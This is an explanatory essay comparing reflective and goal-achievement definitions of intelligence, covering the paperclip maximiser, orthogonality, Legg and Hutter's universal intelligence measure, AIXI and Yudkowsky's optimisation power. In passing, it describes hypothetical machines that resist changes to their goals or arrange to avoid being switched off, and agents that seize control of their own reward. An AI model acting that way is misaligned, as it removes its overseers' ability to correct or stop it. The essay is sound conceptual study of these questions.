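# What should count as intelligence: reflection and self-correction, or effective pursuit of goals

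## The two definitions and the case that divides them

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable machine whose only final goal is to produce paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to illustrate the claim that an artificial mind need not have human motives. In his version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake when designing the machine's goals. The machine then turns the Earth, and then a growing share of space, into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to change its goal. The example has since become standard in arguments about advanced AI. The machine counts as intelligent under one common use of the word but not under another.

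LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, describes the machine as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Only paperclips count, each for as many seconds as it lasts, so ten clips that each last an hour count the same as one that lasts ten hours. The machine would still do science, build technology and gather energy, since these lead to more paperclips.

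There is some disagreement about whether the story was meant to describe a botched instruction. According to AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first. He has since said that he instead had in mind builders who give a machine one goal while its internal processes settle on another, which looks arbitrary to humans. The difference hardly matters for the question of what counts as intelligence, because in both versions the machine is extremely able and its goal is to make paperclips.

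On one view, this machine is supremely intelligent because it plans better than any government and does better research than any laboratory, however odd its goal. On the other, it is not intelligent at all, because intelligence requires seriously questioning whether a goal is worth pursuing, and a machine able to rebuild a planet never does this about paperclips. The AI Alignment Forum entry takes the first view but acknowledges that the machine's conduct "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

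The first verdict relies on the goal-achievement definition, which says a system is intelligent to the extent that it reaches its goals across many environments. The second relies on the reflective definition, which says intelligence requires the ability to examine and correct one's own thinking, including one's aims.

Versions of the first definition are common in AI research. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Stuart Russell's version, that an entity is intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions "expected to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived". The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the same idea into a mathematical measure. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give a version of the second definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They include in "general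 intelligence" the ability to reflect on one's goals and perhaps revise them, whereas many writers mean only the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. They also cite Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 remark that an intelligent mind can step outside whatever it is working on and look back over its own work.

Effective pursuit of goals is a matter of degree, so even a very simple device might have a little intelligence under that definition, whereas the other requires a system to reflect and correct itself before it counts as intelligent. Most everyday cases satisfy both definitions. A good doctor, for example, gets results and catches her own mistakes. We have to choose between the definitions in a case like the paperclip maximiser, which is enormously successful but never reviews its goal.

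### Goals, utility and levels of thinking

In this dispute, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a shopper with a list, a dog chasing a ball, or a chess program. An optimiser is any process that reliably selects outcomes that rank high by some criterion, whether or not it has a mind. A navigation app that compares routes and returns the quickest is an optimiser. A gardener's yearly routine of keeping seed only from the sweetest melons is also an optimiser, even if the gardener has long stopped thinking about it.

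A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but most people in a modern society have reason to, because neglecting it causes trouble that interferes with their other goals. A rough test is to keep asking "what for?" A woman catches the bus to get to work, works to earn money, and wants the money for a holiday with her children. If there is no further answer, the holiday (or the children's company) is a final goal.

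The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. An office manager wants paperclips to hold paper together, while the imagined machine wants them for their own sake and would value paper, people and its own survival only so far as they helped it get paperclips. Humans fit this scheme loosely, and Bostrom allows that people, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no single top goal.

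A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, the standard theory tells it to weigh each number by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. For an action *a* and its possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose someone rates dinner at a favourite restaurant at 10, dinner at the corner café at 6 and no dinner at 0. The café is certainly open, but the restaurant has a 50% chance of being closed, and the diner would find out too late to eat anywhere else. The restaurant's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the café's is 6, so the diner should go to the café. The paperclip maximiser calculates in the same way, with paperclip-seconds in place of dinners. Neither calculation tests whether the dinners or paperclips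 deserve their ratings.

That last question belongs to what philosophers call the meta level, where we think about our own thinking or about whether the task is the right one. Object-level thinking is about the task itself. In Müller and Cannon's example, an adult playing chess with a young child looks for strong moves at the object level. At the meta level, she may notice that she keeps overlooking one side of the board. She may also reflect that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

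In their other example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general keeps reconsidering which objectives matter as the battle changes, and may give up a battle to win the war. The general's thinking is plainly on a higher level than the soldier's, but she revises only instrumental goals, and her final goal of winning the war stays the same.

The paperclip maximiser can reflect on much of its own thinking. It would drop one plan for a better one, as Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to do with its subgoals. It would also look for flaws in its reasoning and try to make itself cleverer, since a cleverer machine makes more paperclips. It could even think about how to preserve its final goal. AI Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry that Yudkowsky wrote with others, separates the search for actions that achieve a goal from questions such as how an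 agent can make sure it keeps pursuing that goal, and a paperclip maximiser has use for both. But it never judges its final goal by any standard other than paperclips. The reflective definition therefore excludes the machine only because of its last few words, "including one's aims". A definition that only required a system to correct its thinking about means would include it.

### The orthogonality thesis

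Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind like this is possible. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that how clever an agent is doesn't settle what it ultimately wants. With a few exceptions, a mind of any ability could have any final goal.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, every point stands for a possible agent. Müller and Cannon give the example of chess computers, which differ in ability but all have the same goal. Goals can also vary while ability stays the same. A route-finding program could look for the quickest, cheapest or prettiest road, depending on its setting, and be equally good at finding each.

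Bostrom stipulates that "intelligence" here means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given goal. It is close to, but not quite the same as, the goal-achievement definition, since a brilliant planner with no resources may achieve very little.

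Bostrom explicitly sets aside a richer sense of "rationality," used by some philosophers, in which certain preferences are irrational however well a person pursues them. He takes an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and his argument requires only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, because he might plan flawlessly to satisfy his strange preference.

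The thesis concerns only which agents are logically possible. Bostrom adds that it does not follow that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. He also admits exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. According to the AI Alignment Forum entry on the thesis, the claim is only that at least one possible design combines high intelligence with a given goal, and some designs may suit some goals badly.

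That entry also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak form, some possible agent pursues paperclip-making for its own sake, since making paperclips is a problem a mind can solve. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or defective in any way. Suppose aliens offered a person a fortune for every paperclip. A machine that simply wanted paperclips could work out how to make them at least as well as that person, or a superintelligent version of that person, could. Stating the two forms does not establish that either is true.

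### Three jobs for a definition

A stipulated definition cannot be false, but its usefulness depends on its purpose. People who define "intelligence" usually want to record how the word is used, measure a quantity, or predict performance. Definitions of "fit" can serve the same three purposes. A lexicographer wants to record whom English speakers call fit, a physiologist wants to measure something such as how much oxygen a runner can take up in a minute, and a coach wants to predict who will still be running at the thirtieth kilometre. They may well arrive at three different definitions without any of them being mistaken.

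A definition that reports ordinary usage is right if it matches how competent speakers apply the word. This test is awkward for "intelligence" because the word is what Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call someone intelligent is partly to praise them. A person who won't call the paperclip maximiser intelligent may therefore be withholding praise, denying that it has some ability, or both, and it is often hard to tell which.

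Other definitions pick out a property to measure, and they work if different examiners applying them to the same system get the same answer. The risk is that people come to treat the measurement as the property itself. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had become "what the tests test". The same risk exists in AI. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Morris and co-authors grades progress towards artificial general intelligence by what a system can accomplish, not by the processes inside it, partly because outcomes are easier to test. This approach counts reflection only if it shows up in results.

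The third job, and the one Bostrom has in mind, is to pick out a property that supports predictions. He says he focuses on instrumental rationality because it is the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. If we know what an agent wants and how good it is at finding means to get it, we can predict something about its behaviour before seeing any of it.

People who favour the goal-achievement definition tend to want a measurement or a forecast, while those who favour the reflective definition often start from what people ordinarily admire in a human mind and ask whether the machine has it. But some people who deny that the paperclip maximiser is intelligent are also making a forecast. The AI Alignment Forum entry on orthogonality describes their view as the belief that an AI built to make paperclips "would reflect on those goals, reject them as being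 stupid", and come to value all sapient life. Mitchell also doubts that intelligence can be separated from an agent's goals and values, and she looks to psychology and neuroscience for the answer.

Claims of this sort are about what minds do, so no choice of words can make them true. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this point in a footnote about a related question, whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. They say that settling an open empirical question by definition is a poor way to find anything out. Likewise, whether a paperclip maximiser could exist does not depend on whether the definition of intelligence requires reflection on aims. The dispute is merely verbal to the extent that it disappears once each side has said what its definition is for.

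### Why the word came to carry so much weight

For much of its history, "intelligence" was a word that psychologists and teachers argued over. It took on a different importance when people began to draw conclusions from it about the future of the human species. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects the early statements. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

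The best-known version came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this passage as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion".

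Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he also wrote that it would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The website Gizmodo noted that people who quote him often leave out this condition. By 1970 he was warning that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could arrange for operators who would not do it, and that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians.

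In this form, the argument depends heavily on what "intelligence" includes. Good's definition covers all the intellectual activities of human beings. If asking whether a goal is worth having is one of them, then an ultraintelligent machine is by definition far better at it than any person, which raises the question of why it would go on making paperclips. The same question arises in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which put the paperclip maximiser into print. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". A few pages later he wrote that a superintelligence might have paperclips as its sole goal.

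## Scoring success across many environments

Bostrom's superintelligent paperclip maker is less puzzling if "intelligent" simply means very good at getting results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the most exact rule for scoring results. They started by collecting other people's definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own.

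Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that most of the definitions they collected treat intelligence as something an individual shows in dealing with an environment. Most also connect it with success at some goal, and with adapting to different goals and surroundings. Combining these features, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention learning, planning or understanding, because an agent without them would fail in many environments.

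A few of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected are closer to the reflective definition. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, thought the fundamental faculty was "judgement, otherwise called good sense". The psychologist L. L. Thurstone included the capacity to hold back an instinctive response and rethink it. Under Legg and Hutter's own definition, judgement and second thoughts count only if they improve results. But no definition on the list explicitly requires an intelligent being to question its final goals.

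### The formula

Legg and Hutter expressed their definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

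An "environment" here includes the rule that hands out rewards as well as the way the world works. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two environments. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π (pi) stands for the agent and μ (mu) for a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent earns on average in μ. Σ means "add up", and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

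K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce them.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong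 answer on an intelligence test.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but describes the reasoning behind the weights given to each environment as "a particular type of Bayesian thinking". Someone could agree that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and still reject these weights.

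Complexity is also different from difficulty. *Universal Intelligence* describes an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing this world takes a long program, but any agent can succeed in it.

### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that describes chess can be one word long in a language with a built-in command for playing chess, but may take pages in a language without one. The reference machine is the idealised computer whose programming language we use to measure the length of every program.

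Suppose two agents, a specialist and a generalist, are scored in three environments. The specialist scores a perfect 1 in environment A and 0 in the other two, while the generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| | A | B | C | Specialist's total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Bits on the first machine | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 | about 0.244 |
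| Bits on the second machine | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.2625 |

On the first machine the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, and the generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, so the specialist is slightly ahead. On the second machine the weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1/8, and the same generalist scores more than four times as much as the same specialist.

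Kolmogorov complexity partly limits this problem. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, but a two-bit change alters a weight by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

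Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They use a slightly broader class of environments and count later rewards for less. They call a set of weights universal if every environment in the class has a positive weight and the weights add up to no more than 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. One of their results is that for any computable policy π and any number ε > 0, however small, there is a universal set of weights under which

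Υ(π) > Υ_max − ε

where Υ_max is the highest score that any policy can get under the same weights. Any policy that a computer could follow is therefore almost the most intelligent one possible on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

The choice of weights can also make any policy's score collapse. For any policy, there is a possible environment that gives no reward forever after that policy's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. If nearly all the weight is on this environment, the policy scores close to 0, and a policy with a different first action scores close to 1.

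One agent would rank above another on every reference machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens in their class of environments, because whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in a different one.

These proofs use weights chosen to produce bad results, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that generate those weights unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on some standard computer leaves open which computer should be the standard. The measure therefore gives definite scores only after someone has decided which environments count as simple.

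### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

For any reference machine, we can ask which agent would score highest. Hutter had already described it and named it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights in the formula as its initial degrees of belief. After each observation it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward:

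best policy = the π that maximises Σ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ | h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, w(μ | h) is the current weight of environment μ, and V(π, μ | h) is the expected future reward from following policy π in μ. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full calculation, which extends to the end of the agent's life and alternates between picking the best action and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

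Suppose AIXI faces two buttons and only two hypotheses are possible. Under the first, which takes 2 bits to describe, only the left button gives a reward. Under the second, which takes 3 bits, only the right one does. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so AIXI rates the left button twice as likely to give a reward and presses it. If it gets no reward, the weight of the first hypothesis falls to zero, and AIXI presses the right button from then on.

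AIXI needs no separate instruction to be curious, because it experiments when it expects the information to bring more reward later. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. The report also stresses that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments, given the weights.

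No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for something, we would have to try all the shorter programs and see what they produced. Some never stop running, and no general method can identify all of these, so a short program that has been running for a year might still produce the right output tomorrow. *Universal Intelligence* adds that even if we knew all the complexities, working out the expected rewards exactly would be practically impossible.

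Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, so Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness first studied whether this could be a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

AIXI can also get stuck following a poor policy. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI whose initial weights strongly favour a world that looks ordinary but gives no further reward once the agent departs from a prescribed policy. AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Under the policy, this world and the ordinary one produce the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence that it is in the ordinary one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI had been expected to eventually act optimally in every computable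 environment, but that it does not with a bad choice of weights.

An AIXI agent like this updates its beliefs perfectly but never drops a bad assumption. Extra exploration helps, but Leike and Hutter warn that the best-known version must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

### Whose goal the agent pursues

AIXI revises its beliefs about the world and its plans, but never its final goal. It receives reward as a number and chooses actions to maximize the expected total, with no step at which it could decide that the reward is not worth having. If it learns that reward now comes from solving puzzles instead of winning games, it changes only its instrumental goals. Legg and Hutter compare it to an animal that learns new tricks but always for the same treats.

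AIXI also has a policy that nothing in its environment can overwrite, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. A physical machine, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, so someone could alter its code. Researchers have begun to extend the theory to agents of this kind.

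*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that putting the reward in the environment is artificial, since the universe does not give anyone rewards. It also says that the agent should not control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever and do nothing else. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human equivalent may be taking drugs.

Stuart Russell's definition, quoted earlier, uses the entity's own goal, so it doesn't require a list of environments or a reference machine. But it provides no common scale for comparing a chess player who wants to win with a gardener who wants better melons. Measures of "optimisation power", which rate how far an agent can push the world towards outcomes it prefers, are one attempt at such a scale.

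The paperclip maximiser does very well by Russell's standard, because it wants paperclips and gets them. Its score on Legg and Hutter's formula is less certain. If it ignored the reward and looked for paperclips in every environment, it would do badly in most of them, however clever it was. It would score highly only if it pursued the reward, perhaps because it expected this to lead to paperclips later. The formula measures ability only in agents that are trying to get the reward, so anyone who cites it to show that the machine is intelligent must add that it could pursue other goals equally well if it had a reason to.

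Both approaches judge an action by what the agent could have known. In another example from *Universal Intelligence*, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Whenever the player says yes, the man hands over the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who does. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but that would not make him more intelligent. Russell's definition covers this case with the words "given what it has perceived". Legg and Hutter average over many environments, and those in which the obvious pattern continues count for more because they are simpler.

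### What the score leaves out

An agent's score does not depend on how much computation it uses. Legg and Hutter collected several definitions that require an intelligent system to use limited time and resources well, but they rejected this requirement. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns slowly does score lower, because it misses rewards while it is still learning.

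The score also doesn't distinguish between what an agent learned during the test and what it knew beforehand, a distinction that the AI researcher François Chollet made central to his own definition. Prior knowledge can matter more than general ability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would know nothing about roads at first. Google's driving software would be much safer on Earth, although AIXI would beat it in environments unrelated to driving. Humans may not score very highly either. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might do better.

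Under the formula, an agent's score also doesn't depend on how it reaches its decisions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Most people would say that it has no intelligence. Leike and Hutter's mathematics shows that such a lookup table could score almost as high as AIXI. Later rewards count for less, so the table only has to copy AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period, and can then repeat one action forever. Nobody could work out the entries, but the table exists as a mathematical object.

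Legg and Hutter accept this result. They write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They think the definition is better because it leaves out inner workings, since it can then cover people, animals and machines without assuming that they all think alike. A list of required abilities would probably be a list of human ones, and a machine might succeed by means that humans lack. They give a similar answer to John Searle, who argued that a system could seem intelligent without understanding anything. If understanding improves performance, the score already reflects it, and if it makes no measurable difference, they see no practical reason to look for it.

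Scoring success across many environments works well for anyone who wants to know what a machine can do. It also captures much of what the reflective definition requires, since an agent that notices a mistake in its plan will usually get more reward. It does not capture the questioning of final goals, because the environment decides what earns reward. An agent gains nothing by concluding that the reward is pointless, and it loses points if it then stops trying. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes a milder case. People given a puzzle game may accept a lower score because they would rather enjoy the game, while an AI agent built for it pursues only points. Comparing their scores would then partly measure how strongly each pursued points.

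Chen also objects that definitions based on success in an environment are too broad, because tardigrades survive extreme cold and some viruses infect many species, yet hardly anyone considers them intelligent. This objection weakens the idea of intelligence as adaptation more than it weakens the formula. *Universal Intelligence* gives a low score even to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, because it can do only one thing, and a tardigrade would presumably fail most of the tests too. Chen also says that such definitions undervalue planning. But an agent that cannot plan loses points in one of the test environments in *Universal Intelligence*, a playground slide where an agent earns a little by resting at the bottom and much more by first climbing up for no reward and then sliding down.

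### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals mostly still define intelligence by success but change other parts of the definition. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) starts from the ability to produce new examples of something from given ones, as a person who has read many sonnets might write another. A set of tests then measures how well the new examples fit the category. Legg and Hutter's measure is a special case in which the examples are sequences of actions and the test is how close they come to the maximum reward.

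Genewein and colleagues use the original measure as a guide to progress beyond human-level AI. They put AIXI at the far end of a continuous scale, and define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They do not apply the formula literally, and say that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks that interest people now or in the future. This would make the measure more relevant to human life, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

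Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction alone is not enough, since a weather forecasting system predicts well and few people call it intelligent. The benefit must also come from the prediction, which rules out pure luck. Chen lets each agent decide what counts as a benefit, so a person who sacrifices something for their family can be acting intelligently. A paperclip maximiser that predicts well and values only paperclips would also count as intelligent.

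Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, say that an intelligent agent must have motivation, predict what it will perceive, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience. They classify the ability to create new goals as a property of human beings and not of intelligence, because they want to avoid a definition biased towards humans. In their view, "an uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent" if it achieves its goals effectively. But the ability to create new goals might still be necessary for some kinds of thinking, even if it has been seen so far only in humans.

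## Steering outcomes, and how that differs from power or luck

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a scale that can compare agents with different goals, such as a chess player who wants to win and a gardener who wants better melons. It measures how rarely chance alone would produce an outcome as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved.

To use the scale, list every outcome that could have happened and rank them by the agent's preferences. Then count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and compare that number with the total:

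optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent achieves the fourth best. A random pick would do at least that well once in 256 tries on average, and 256 is 2 to the eighth power, so the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. The best outcome would count as 10 bits and the worst as 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. For a rival who ranks the outcomes in the opposite order, the agent's 8-bit result counts as about 0.004 bits.

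In his earlier essay *Optimization*, Yudkowsky considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla is therefore highly optimised, though not optimal, because better cars are possible. The fraction of arrangements that would make a car this good is so small that it is easier to work with as a logarithm.

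The result depends on how we count outcomes. On an archery target with ten rings of equal width, the innermost ring covers a hundredth of the face. Hitting it is worth about 6.6 bits if we go by area, but 3.3 if we treat the ten rings as equally likely. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several later proposals, with the aim of doing for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information.

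Rarity is also different from difficulty. One reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same. In the second, they must form a music file that sounds nice. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Success at the second is worth less because far more outputs satisfy it. Yet a few lines of code solve the first, while the second takes real work. Yudkowsky replied that the first looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be harder for someone guessing at random.

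### Telling skill from luck

A person who wins a lottery by picking the right six numbers out of 49 has achieved a goal that had a one in 14 million chance, or nearly 24 bits, but she did so by luck.

One remedy is to rate the plan instead of the outcome, by asking how many of the available plans had an expected utility at least as high as the one the agent chose. A lottery ticket returns less on average than it costs, so keeping the money would have been a better plan. Rating plans this way requires knowing the probabilities, and an observer who knows less than the agent may underrate a good plan. According to *Optimization*, the main sign of this mistake would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

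Yudkowsky also requires that talk of goals should help us predict something. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone could afterwards invent a mind that wanted that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. But describing what this mind wanted takes as long as writing out the tosses, so the invented goal explains nothing. "Deep Blue is trying to win and is very good at chess" is a short description that lets us predict the result of game after game, even when we cannot predict a single move. With a billiards shot, by contrast, we normally have to work through the collisions to know where the balls will end up.

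One reader pointed out that a rare result can be evidence against skill. For example, someone who plays the piano only slightly better than random key presses is probably not a concert pianist. Similarly, if we know that any real optimiser in some field would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that no optimiser was at work, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

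We can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry large currents at high temperatures. The cables are an excellent solution to the instrumental problem of moving electricity, whatever the aliens used it for.

### Why intelligence is more than a number of bits

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with raw optimisation power. He kept this definition in a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

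"Efficient" is there because, as a reader of *Optimization* noted, the best method with unlimited time and computing power is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. An agent that gets 8 bits from 2 units of resource scores 4 bits per unit, while one that gets 10 bits from 10 units scores 1 bit per unit, even though it hit a target four times smaller.

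This division can mislead. Suppose two agents pick outcomes at random until they find one that is good enough. The first wants 8 bits and needs 256 tries on average, while the second wants 10 bits and needs 1,024. They use the same method, but the second gets less than a third as many bits per try, only because its target is higher.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by "resources" made little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how output on a task changes as each input changes, though he thought it would be hard to decide which inputs count as intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion operations may be much better designed than one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, even though the ratios are equal. He would settle for an ordering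 in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He added that market prices would not solve the problem of comparing resources, since somebody has to work out the prices, and stupid investors will produce bad ones.

*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a short summary of his views, gives an alternative divisor, the amount of optimisation that went into making the system. A pocket calculator finds square roots quickly, but most of the credit belongs to the people who worked out the method and built the device.

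"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both can learn to build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but if the rules had allowed it, he could have won by knocking the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have predicted or prevented this because it represented only the chessboard. Yudkowsky doesn't require success in every conceivable universe, since most would be too disorderly for any mind to learn about. He describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in an orderly world.

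### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither works like a brain.

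Predictions can be scored objectively, but the obvious scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the sky is blue, and we give her points equal to the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. If she reports 80%, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If she pretends to be certain, she averages 0.8.

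Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. All scores are zero or below, and higher is better. In base 2, an honest report of 80% averages −0.72, a report of 99% averages −1.34, and a claim of certainty scores minus infinity if it is wrong. Logarithms also give the same total however we divide up a question. If the forecaster gives "blue" a probability of 0.8, and "dry" a probability of 0.5 if the sky is blue, she gives "blue and dry" a probability of 0.4, and the logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5.

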